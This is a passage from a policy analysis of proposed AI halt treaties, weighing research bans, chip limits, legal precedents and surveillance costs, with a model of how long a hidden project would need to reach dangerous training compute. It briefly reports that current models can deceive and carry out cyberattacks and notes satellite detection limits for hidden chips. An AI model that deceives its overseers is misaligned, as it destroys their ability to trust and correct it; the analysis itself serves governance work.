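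These figures are based on a past rate of threefold a year and don't account for sudden breakthroughs, which a small team could make, or for help from AI systems. If AI systems made the 50 people as productive as 200, the five-year gain would be 1.2- to 2.4-fold.

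## What restricting AI research would cost science and civil liberties

The publication ban that slowed secret projects would also stop work by scientists who have no interest in superintelligence. The amount of work it stopped would depend on how officials interpreted Article VIII of the MIRI drafts, which defines restricted research in a few broad categories.

### Four test cases

An optimiser is the part of a training program that sets how much to adjust each weight after an error. The treaty draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* names optimisers among the methods used to create frontier models. Any new optimiser that made training more efficient would therefore count as restricted research, even if its inventor had tried it only on a tiny model. The revised text in *An International Agreement* would restrict it only if it "dramatically" reduced the compute needed for general-purpose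 systems. If efficiency triples every year, an optimiser that halved that compute would deliver about seven and a half months of progress in one paper, which an official could reasonably call either dramatic or ordinary.

Optimisers also work for almost any kind of model. Adam, which developers have used to train many large language models, dates from 2014, three years before the transformer. Its inventors tested it on small networks, for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

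The November text permits and encourages drug discovery, so a model that predicts the shapes of proteins would be legal. The book's research article has no such exemption, but it restricts only improvements to frontier methods, so a biologist's work with known methods would be legal under either draft. DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2, however, adapted ideas from the transformer and added many of its own. If the new ideas in a future protein model also improved language models, the book's draft would restrict those ideas.

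The limit on training could matter more than the limit on research. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 1.07×10²⁴ FLOP to train, just over the threshold of the proposed ban. ESM3's developers would have needed a special exemption under the book's draft.

Interpretability research, which studies what a model's weights compute, can produce methods that also improve training. Suppose a team finds a way to identify which training examples teach a model to deceive people. A developer could use the same technique to find the examples that best teach it mathematics. The book's draft restricts improvements in data selection whatever the researcher's motive. It also lets governments give the new agency money for interpretability research, so the agency could fund a project and then have to ban the result. The November text would allow the method unless its effect on training was large, but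 the team might not know how large it was without a training run that the halt forbids.

Many phone processors contain a neural processing unit, a block of circuits that runs AI models. The book's draft lists these units as AI chips and restricts the design of more efficient ones, so a phone company would need permission to improve that block, but not the rest of the processor.

Manufacturing is a bigger problem, because both drafts restrict advances in making AI-relevant chips. Chipmakers often use a new manufacturing process for phone processors first and for AI chips later, so a ban on improving the process would hold back both. *An International Agreement* points out that inspectors can easily tell finished phone chips from AI chips, which makes tracking easier but doesn't help an engineer whose work improves both. Under the November text, which requires that research "materially advance"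 superintelligence, a lawyer could argue that a better phone chip doesn't qualify, but the text's commentary suggests that officials might later add research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently to the restrictions.

### Who would decide

In both drafts, a Research Controls division with a representative from each member government would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and propose changes. The same officials would help write the rules and apply them. The book's draft lets governments dispute how others carry out the treaty but gives individual researchers no right of appeal, so a researcher facing punishment would have to rely on national courts.

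The division would often have to guess because, as Scher acknowledges, it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. The 2017 transformer paper was mainly about machine translation, which looks like a specific application, so an official applying the November text would probably have let it through. The book's broader wording would probably have covered it, along with a great many papers that came to nothing. A rule broad enough to catch the most important breakthroughs will also stop a lot of harmless work.

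### Earlier limits on research

#### Nuclear secrets

Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produces it, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) explained in *Born Classified* that the government doesn't have to show that anyone leaked the information or took it from official files.

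The government used this law in 1979 to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote it, said he had used only unclassified sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a bomb also requires a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one.

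Warren illustrated how much one idea can matter with an error from the late 1930s, when French physicists working on nuclear chain reactions did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions. No other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Publishing the correction, a few lines of mathematics, would have saved rivals that time, and an algorithmic discovery can do the same.

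The order failed within months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. After another newspaper printed a second letter, which disclosed the secret, the government gave up, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979. During the case, the magazine had asked Warren to lift his order. The government classified his answer and didn't let the defendants read it.

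The law is still in force after 80 years. It has probably worked much better for engineering details that stay inside government laboratories than for ideas that an outsider can figure out.

#### Secret patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a government agency can have a patent application put under a secrecy order if it thinks publication would harm national security. The inventor then gets no patent and may not disclose the invention. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, explains that each order lasts a year but agencies can renew it repeatedly. An inventor can ask the office to lift the order, but the office passes the request to a defence agency, which decides. The office expects only about five such requests a year.

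Invention secrecy orders rarely end. *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a set of official figures published by the non-profit Federation of American Scientists, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. From fiscal year 2020 through 2024, the government imposed 674 new orders and lifted 81. The annual number of new orders rose from 45 to 356 over that period. The orders have kept thousands of inventions out of public patents, but the secrecy makes it almost impossible for outsiders to judge whether they were justified.

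#### Cryptography

Cryptography is the closest precedent for restricting AI research because the controlled information was mathematics and code, and private researchers produced much of it. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography papers might break arms export rules. Researchers published anyway. The next year the NSA obtained secrecy orders against two inventions by private individuals, including a computer science professor, but withdrew both after protests. It then persuaded many researchers to submit papers for voluntary review.

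Export controls lasted longer. *An International Agreement* says that the government used arms regulations to hold back private cryptography until 1996, when it moved most encryption products to less strict export rules. These rules still required licences for much encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's encryption controls in court in 1995. As a graduate student, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code. A federal district court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 by two votes to one, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. *Bernstein v. United States* therefore left no binding appeals ruling,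 although another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

Export controls delayed strong encryption and weakened some exported products, but they didn't stop the technology from spreading. Most people now use it every day for payments and messages. This precedent is a reason to doubt that similar controls would hold back algorithms for decades.

#### Gain-of-function research

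In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. It asked scientists with existing funding to pause voluntarily. Officials later let about half the affected projects continue. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of risky proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another stop to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

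This measure had exemptions and a definite end, and it was easy to enforce because the government was paying. It didn't bind private laboratories or other countries. Nobody knows how many accidents it prevented, if any.

#### Why AI is harder to restrict

The US government owned or paid for most early work on nuclear weapons, and it could stop much of the virus research by withholding grants. Most secrecy orders also cover inventions developed with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). But large companies pay for most frontier AI from sales and private investment, so cutting public grants would mainly hurt universities.

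AI researchers also share much of their work while it is in progress. Scher notes that computer scientists sometimes do research in public code repositories, a practice that those doing high-risk research would have to give up. Nobody can take back published research, so a ban would have to control new discoveries in an industry that already knows how to build powerful systems. Nuclear secrecy, by contrast, began when a few governments held most of the important knowledge.

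### Could a research ban survive in court?

#### The United States

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an order that forbids someone to publish something before it appears. As Warren explained, courts start with a heavy presumption that such an order is unconstitutional. In 1931 the Supreme Court recognised a very narrow exception for cases such as publishing troop movements in wartime.

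Warren applied that exception to the hydrogen bomb article partly because Congress had passed a specific law on nuclear secrets. He also found that publication threatened "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable" harm, a test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He reasoned that a mistaken ban could be corrected later, but that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

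MIRI could make the same argument about superintelligence, and Congress could pass a law on AI research. But a paper that makes training 10 per cent more efficient does no immediate harm. The danger comes from many such papers over several years, so a judge would struggle to find that any one of them met the test. The government would have a much better case for blocking publication of a single discovery that let anyone train a dangerous model on a few chips. Even then, it would have to persuade the court that such a model was dangerous, whereas nobody in 1979 doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do.

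The Progressive case is also a weak precedent, because a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts and the appeals court cancelled the order without deciding whether it had been lawful. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought secrecy orders on private inventors could be challenged under the First Amendment, but knew of no such challenge. A treaty would not solve the First Amendment problem, because it cannot override the Constitution.

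The government has more freedom to regulate what people do than what they publish. It could probably ban large training runs and attach conditions to research grants. American export law also requires a licence to share some technologies with foreigners, even inside the United States. The November text's list of approved training methods is easier to defend because it leaves people free to publish. Article VIII's ban on teaching and publishing is the part most likely to fail.

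#### The European Union and China

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be free of constraint, but it allows limits that have a basis in law, are necessary and proportionate, and respect the essence of the right. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints closely but doesn't rule them out. A narrow research ban might therefore have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge in Europe than in the United States. But it would reverse current policy, since the EU's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and EU export rules generally exempt basic research and information already in the public domain. Some national constitutions would add obstacles. Germany's, for example, allows limits on scientific freedom only to protect other constitutional values, such as human life.

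China's constitution also guarantees freedom of scientific research, but it forbids citizens to use their rights against the interests of the state, and Chinese courts can't strike down a national law. The government could impose a publication ban quickly. It can already classify scientific work as a state secret and restrict exports of listed technologies, which have included some recommendation algorithms.

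That power makes China's compliance harder to judge. If Chinese researchers stopped publishing on a subject, foreign governments couldn't tell whether the work had ended or become secret. The United States would face similar suspicion if it classified AI research instead of stopping it.

### Lost benefits

Critics of a long pause argued in 2023 that advanced AI could cure diseases, slow ageing and make people many times richer. On this view, delay would lead to deaths from illnesses that better AI would have helped to cure.

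*An International Agreement* accepts that a halt would mean giving up some beneficial AI capabilities, but says people could keep using existing models and building specialised ones. Its drafters hope the research limits will do negligible damage outside AI, even if they have to be fairly broad within it.

Science could probably keep advancing for the first few years of a halt, because researchers could still apply today's methods to new problems. That is less likely over decades, because specialised tools often depend on general advances, as AlphaFold 2 did on the transformer. If nobody may improve general methods, medical researchers will eventually run short of new ones to adapt. The hardware restrictions would also burden anyone who uses a computer.

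Whether restricting research is justified depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks AI is. MIRI argues that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will probably worry more about the lost medicines.

### Harm to safety research

Much of the case for a halt is that it gives researchers time for alignment, the work of learning how to make AI safe. A research ban could slow that work too. The critics argued that alignment and capability are almost inseparable, and their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. The method makes models less likely to produce harmful answers, but it also helped turn raw language models into useful assistants. A new method of this kind would fall within the book's definition of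 restricted research, which names reinforcement learning algorithms.

The critics also expected governments to require approval for safety experiments, which could slow researchers as drug regulation slows medical trials. Scher thinks automated review could be much faster than existing reviews of medical research. That would help with routine work, but people would still have to review the hard cases, including safety methods that also improve training.

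The drafts make some allowance for safety. The book's council could permit larger training runs for safety evaluations. Officials could also classify alignment research as "controlled", which would let it continue under supervision, and they should do so by default. MIRI wants years of success in alignment before the halt ends, so a ban that held alignment back could prolong the halt. Safety claims need criticism more than most claims do, but supervised research would still have fewer outside critics if its results stayed secret.

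### Surveillance and permanent control

A research ban would affect many people who had done nothing wrong. The book's draft lets the agency monitor the whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. The November text improves on this by limiting the monitoring to employment status. Scher's list of possible checks includes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project, and secure workplaces where researchers can't bring their own phones. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

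Both MIRI drafts suggest that governments might consider extending the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. Publishing a better optimiser would fall far short of that, but researchers who were unsure what the law prohibited might avoid the whole field.

The critics' larger fear was that the system would never end. They expected governments to extend a temporary halt because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe. They argued that as training became cheaper, governments would have to watch more people and computers, and a long halt might require something like a global police state. They pointed to Germany, which suspended part of its nuclear power industry for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The suspension became part of a complete phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023.

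The secrecy orders support part of this argument, since each formally lasts only a year but few of them end. An expiry date therefore offers little protection if the officials who want a restriction also decide whether to renew it. By contrast, the pause in funding for virus research, which officials presented from the start as temporary while they worked out a new policy, ended after three years. For AI, legislatures or another body outside the enforcement agency should have to vote for each renewal and publish their reasons.

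MIRI replies that the danger of permanent control is greater without a halt. If a company learned to build superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. *An International Agreement* says a halt would give societies time to build institutions that could prevent this. To guard against abuse, it proposes narrow legal powers, control by several countries and transparency. It also points out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research.

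This is a good argument for some kind of halt if superintelligence is close. It doesn't show that the halt must include a research ban, because a limit on training could also keep a company from building such a system, at least for a while. The existing powers mentioned are also not entirely reassuring, since many people think some already go too far.

MIRI's better argument for the research ban is that it could spare governments from having to monitor home computers. Monitoring tens of thousands of specialists is a serious intrusion, but monitoring everyone who owns a powerful computer would be much worse. The argument works only if the ban slows progress enough to make the wider monitoring unnecessary. Otherwise, governments might end up monitoring both groups.

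## How long a halt could last with each combination of limits

Tracking tens of thousands of specialists would be hard to justify unless it made a halt last much longer. A simple model of a secret project gives a rough estimate of how much time a research ban and a limit on chips would each add to a halt.

Let D be the training compute that governments judge dangerous, measured with the methods in use on the day the halt begins. Let S be the compute that the project's hidden chips can deliver in a year. Each year, methods become a times as efficient and the project's hardware grows h-fold. A year-long training run is then enough after

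t = ln(D/S) ÷ (ln a + ln h)

years.

### Four cases

About 800 hidden H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. If a dangerous run takes 10²⁸ FLOP, they are short by a factor of 1,000. The first results column below assumes this gap, and the other two assume about 8,000 and 80 hidden chips.

| Further limits during the halt | a | h | Wait if D/S = 1,000 | D/S = 100 | D/S = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
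| None | 3 | 1.4 | 4.8 years | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |
| Chips only | 3 | 1 | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Research only | 1.3 | 1.4 | 11.5 years | 7.7 years | 15.4 years |
| Both | 1.3 | 1 | 26.3 years | 17.6 years | 35.1 years |

These values are illustrative. A threefold gain is the older estimate of algorithmic progress, and a 1.3-fold gain is the high end of what might remain if a ban removed nine-tenths of research effort. Hardware growth of 1.4-fold is slightly more than the yearly improvement in what a fixed budget can buy. In the model, a project under chip limits never gets more or better chips.

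The two restrictions prolong a halt much more together than separately. Chip limits add 1.5 years if algorithmic research continues, but almost 15 years if it is restricted. When the efficiency of algorithms triples every year, 40 per cent growth in hardware adds little to overall progress, but once algorithms have nearly stopped improving, hardware accounts for most of the progress that remains.

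The D/S = 100 column is worth taking seriously because nobody could currently rule out a hidden group of 8,000 chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners.

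"Chip limits" here means anything that keeps new hardware away from the project, whether or not it caps production. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, inspectors only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement starts. Perfect tracking would therefore have the same effect in this model as closing the factories. A production cap is still valuable as insurance against imperfect tracking. If leaks let hidden hardware grow 1.2-fold a year, the wait with both restrictions falls from 26 years to 15.5.

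### When the ranking changes

Research limits beat chip limits when they cut the yearly growth in the project's effective compute by a larger factor. In the example, a research ban cuts it by a factor of 2.3 (from 3 to 1.3) and chip limits by a factor of 1.4. The size of the gap drops out of the comparison, so the ranking is the same for 80 hidden chips as for 8,000. It does depend on the growth rates:

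| Assumption (D/S = 1,000) | Neither | Chips only | Research only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values used above | 4.8 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 26.3 |
| Methods improve tenfold a year, or 1.5-fold under a ban | 2.6 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 17.0 |
| The ban leaks, and methods still improve 2.2-fold | 4.8 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Hidden hardware grows 2.5-fold a year without chip limits | 3.4 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 26.3 |
| Research slows to 1.5-fold anyway, or 1.2-fold under a ban | 9.3 | 17.0 | 13.3 | 37.9 |

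In the final three rows, a halt could last longer with chip limits than with research limits, though only slightly longer in two of them. Much higher values of a are available, such as the 9- to 900-fold yearly falls in the price of a given AI capability that Tadepalli cites, but these falls also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions and distillation.

The weakest assumption is that a stays constant. If research effort stopped growing when the halt began, the earlier equation for research with diminishing returns would apply, and progress would slow every year even without a research ban. Starting from a threefold rate, the wait would be 10 to 13 years with no further limits, 13 to 17 with a research ban and at least 56 with chip limits alone. On these assumptions the ranking reverses, because hidden hardware keeps growing by 40 per cent a year while ideas get harder to find.

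Research effort will probably keep growing, though, if factories keep supplying laboratories with chips for experiments. A real cap on chip production would slow both terms in the model, the growth of the project's hardware and the improvement of everyone's methods. The four-case table counts only the effect on hardware, so it probably underestimates the value of chip limits by a good deal.

The 56-year estimate assumes smooth progress, so it shouldn't be very reassuring. One discovery as important as the transformer would shorten it to about 20 years if it cut the compute needed 7-fold, or to 5 years if it cut it 77-fold. Those are the two estimates of the transformer's own effect. Research limits are the only restriction aimed at such discoveries.

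### Open withdrawal

A government that leaves the halt openly doesn't need to hide its chips, so the stock it already owns replaces S. The next table covers a country that has a tenth of the world's AI chips, withdraws after five years, and wants to do a training run that would have taken 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods available when the halt began. The world stock starts at the extrapolated 40 million H100-equivalents.

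| Chips during the five years | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Production stays at its 2026 level | 2 hours | 5 days |
| Production stops | 7 hours | 19 days |
| Production stops and 99 per cent of existing chips are gone | 30 days | 5.3 years |

Retiring old chips is now the best single measure. It works from the first day, before a research ban has had time to matter, and lengthens a 72-day run to about 20 years. Stopping production while leaving existing chips in use achieves little. These figures leave out experiments, which could make each of them ten times longer. Even so, the country would finish within about seven weeks under a research ban alone, and within three days under a production stop alone.

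The estimate of 5.3 years is too optimistic for a country with its own chip factories, which could probably make enough new training chips within a year or two. Fithian concedes in Nautilus that it would be much harder to impose a pause on a superpower than to agree on one with it. Other governments could slow such a country down a lot by cutting off parts for its factories. That threat is more effective if the country has few chips left when it withdraws.

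Better methods undo much of the benefit of retiring chips, as the 30-day figure shows. Progress in methods is also harder to reverse than an excess of chips, because a government can't confiscate what its researchers have learned.

### Lowering the threshold every year

Governments could leave research unrestricted and keep pace with improving methods by lowering both the training threshold and the number of chips that people may hold without inspection.

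| Yearly gain | Threshold after 5 years (from 10²⁴ FLOP) | After 10 years | Years until a 16-chip limit falls below one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.7×10²³ | 7.3×10²² | 10.6 |
| 2 | 3.1×10²² | 9.8×10²⁰ | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.1×10²¹ | 1.7×10¹⁹ | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.3×10²⁰ | 1.7×10¹⁶ | 1.5 |

If the ban's compute threshold fell threefold each year, then in a little over four years it would reach the level at which the MIRI drafts begin monitoring training but do not ban it. After ten years, a single H100 could exceed the threshold in about 12 hours, and the experiments in the 2017 transformer paper would together have exceeded it. A university machine learning course would find it hard to stay below that threshold.

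*How to Catch a GPU* argues that as the threshold fell, the search for hidden chips would fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. If a dangerous run takes 100,000 chips today, roughly what Astra needed, and efficiency triples every year, the number needed would fall below the satellites' detection limit of 10,000 in 2.1 years. Tracking new chips would keep working for much longer. Inspections of declared facilities would become more expensive but stay just as effective, because inspectors check each chip.

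A falling threshold therefore works well for a halt of a few years, and it spares governments from deciding what scientists may study. For a ten-year halt, it works only if methods improve slowly. That could happen without a ban, for the reasons given above, but a government that chose this option would be betting on it. Developers can also replace some training with extra inference, so even a threshold that kept pace with training methods would allow some progress.

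### Halts of one or two years

With neither restriction, the secret project in the main example gains a factor of 4.2 in the first year and 17.6 over two years. After two years, a thousandfold gap has shrunk to 57-fold, which is still a wide margin. A two-year halt would fail only if the project were large and methods improved very fast. For example, 8,000 hidden chips and a tenfold yearly gain would close the gap in 1.7 years. Otherwise, a short halt needs neither a research ban nor a cap on chips.

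A lasting halt needs China to take part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years. Gan estimates that a pause by the leader alone would last 12 months, using a model in which the follower slows down as it catches up.

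Whether such a short halt is worth having depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. A joint pause with continued safety research reduces it to 27 per cent if the pause lasts 12 months, 7 per cent if it lasts 24 and 2.3 per cent if it lasts 36. On those figures, the case for pausing for two or three years would be strong, but the case for ten would be weak. However, the scenario assumes that each year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the remaining danger, and that whichever country first builds AI better than the top human experts then ends the danger everywhere. Without the second assumption, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79 per cent, almost the same as in a race.

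The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month pause during a period of rapid AI progress. A pause at the start of that period adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard (for small values, roughly the probability of catastrophe) but later reduces it by 0.20. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk overall, because the model already in use is dangerous by then. The benefit of an early pause may also disappear if danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of progress, because compute accumulated during the pause allows faster progress afterwards. A limit on chips would reduce this buildup, which is the basis of the overhang objection, even in a halt too short to need a limit for other reasons.

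### Restricting only the riskiest research

Some proposals would leave most research free but restrict the use of AI to improve AI. This restriction would add only modestly to a halt. Earlier estimates suggested that methods might improve about twofold a year if existing models quadrupled research effort, and about 1.6-fold without their help. With hidden hardware growing 1.4-fold a year, the slower improvement in methods would extend the wait from 6.7 years to 8.6. However, the secret project could ignore the rule and run its own copies of public models.

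Enforcement would also reach further than the rule's narrow wording suggests, because someone would have to check what people ask existing models to do. Inspectors might limit their checks to jobs that use a lot of computing, but Ansari warns that heavy computing use becomes a less reliable sign of prohibited work as models become more efficient.

Outside a halt, such a restriction could matter more, because each new model would otherwise help to build the next. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own trial uses 14 days, which Lifland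 expects would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout. His forecasting model has wide uncertainty, but the delays would have to be many times longer than he estimates for a waiting period of this length to replace a halt.

The Institute for Progress suggested another approach in August 2026. Governments would define thresholds at which automated AI research poses severe risks. If a company crossed one, governments would give it incentives to move chips and staff into serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. The plan isn't meant to be a halt, and the institute says AI might still improve much faster under it than it does today.

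Still, if companies moved half of their research effort elsewhere, the initial gain would fall from 3-fold to between 1.7- and 2.2-fold a year. If that lower rate lasted, the secret project's wait would rise from 4.8 years to between 6 and 8. That is about as long as the wait under chip limits in the basic model (6.3 years), or somewhat longer, and shifting research effort requires no list of forbidden subjects and no tracking of scientists. But the incentives to shift it would have to be worth more to companies than a lead in AI, and a company that moved chips to inference could move them back to research in days.

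### How much time each side wants

| Position | Time wanted | What it would restrict | Wait in the model (D/S = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Potentially decades | Training and research, with tracking of all chips | 26 years if tracking is perfect, 11.5 if hidden hardware keeps growing |
| Hardwired pause | About ten years, perhaps more | Production and use of training-capable chips | 6 years if methods improve 3-fold a year, 10 if 2-fold, 26 if 1.3-fold |
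| Amodei | An extra year or two, without a halt | Speed of AI self-improvement | 4.8 years with no further limits |
| Institute for Progress | No fixed period | The riskiest automated research | 6 to 8 years if half of research effort moves |

MIRI wants a halt to last decades because it expects alignment to be hard and doesn't trust the usual shortcut of having AI systems do the alignment research. The drafters argue that early systems may not be good enough, that stronger ones are more dangerous to build, and that nobody could be sure either kind was trying to help. They also argue that governments can end a long halt early if the problem turns out to be easy. This is a fair argument for an agreement without an expiry date, though the history of secrecy orders suggests that ending restrictions early is harder than it sounds. If a halt does need to last decades, only the combination in the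 last row of the four-case table comes close to lasting long enough, and research limits are hard to avoid.

The hardwired-pause plan needs less time, so it can do without a research ban as long as methods improve no more than about twofold a year. Mint acknowledges that more efficient training would make cheating easier to hide. The plan is the only one of the four that retires the existing chips, which makes it the strongest against open withdrawal.

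Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so he expects that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. He rejects a halt because he thinks safe AI is possible, sees great benefits in it and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Lifland answers that nobody is a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to slowing a car in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon when the driver ought to stop. He assumes six more generations of Claude, so a 14-day wait for each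 would add up to 12 weeks.

People who reject any halt start from costs that are easier to see than the dangers. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses the cancer cures that an eighteen-month pause might delay and whether product liability could replace a pause. Nathan Lambert, a participant, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which is a problem for any rule that depends on measuring it. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes competition with China as an obstacle even to a slowdown. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harm clumsy regulation could do.

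Opponents of a halt can also cite the model, because nobody knows D and estimates of S depend on poor counts of chips. If a dangerous run took only a tenth of the compute assumed here, the wait with no further limits would fall from 4.8 years to 3.2, and the wait with both restrictions would shorten by almost nine years. A government could accept all the drawbacks of a halt and still learn too late that it had set the limit too high. The same uncertainty is also a reason not to continue without a halt, since developers don't know D either, and larger training runs bring them closer to it.
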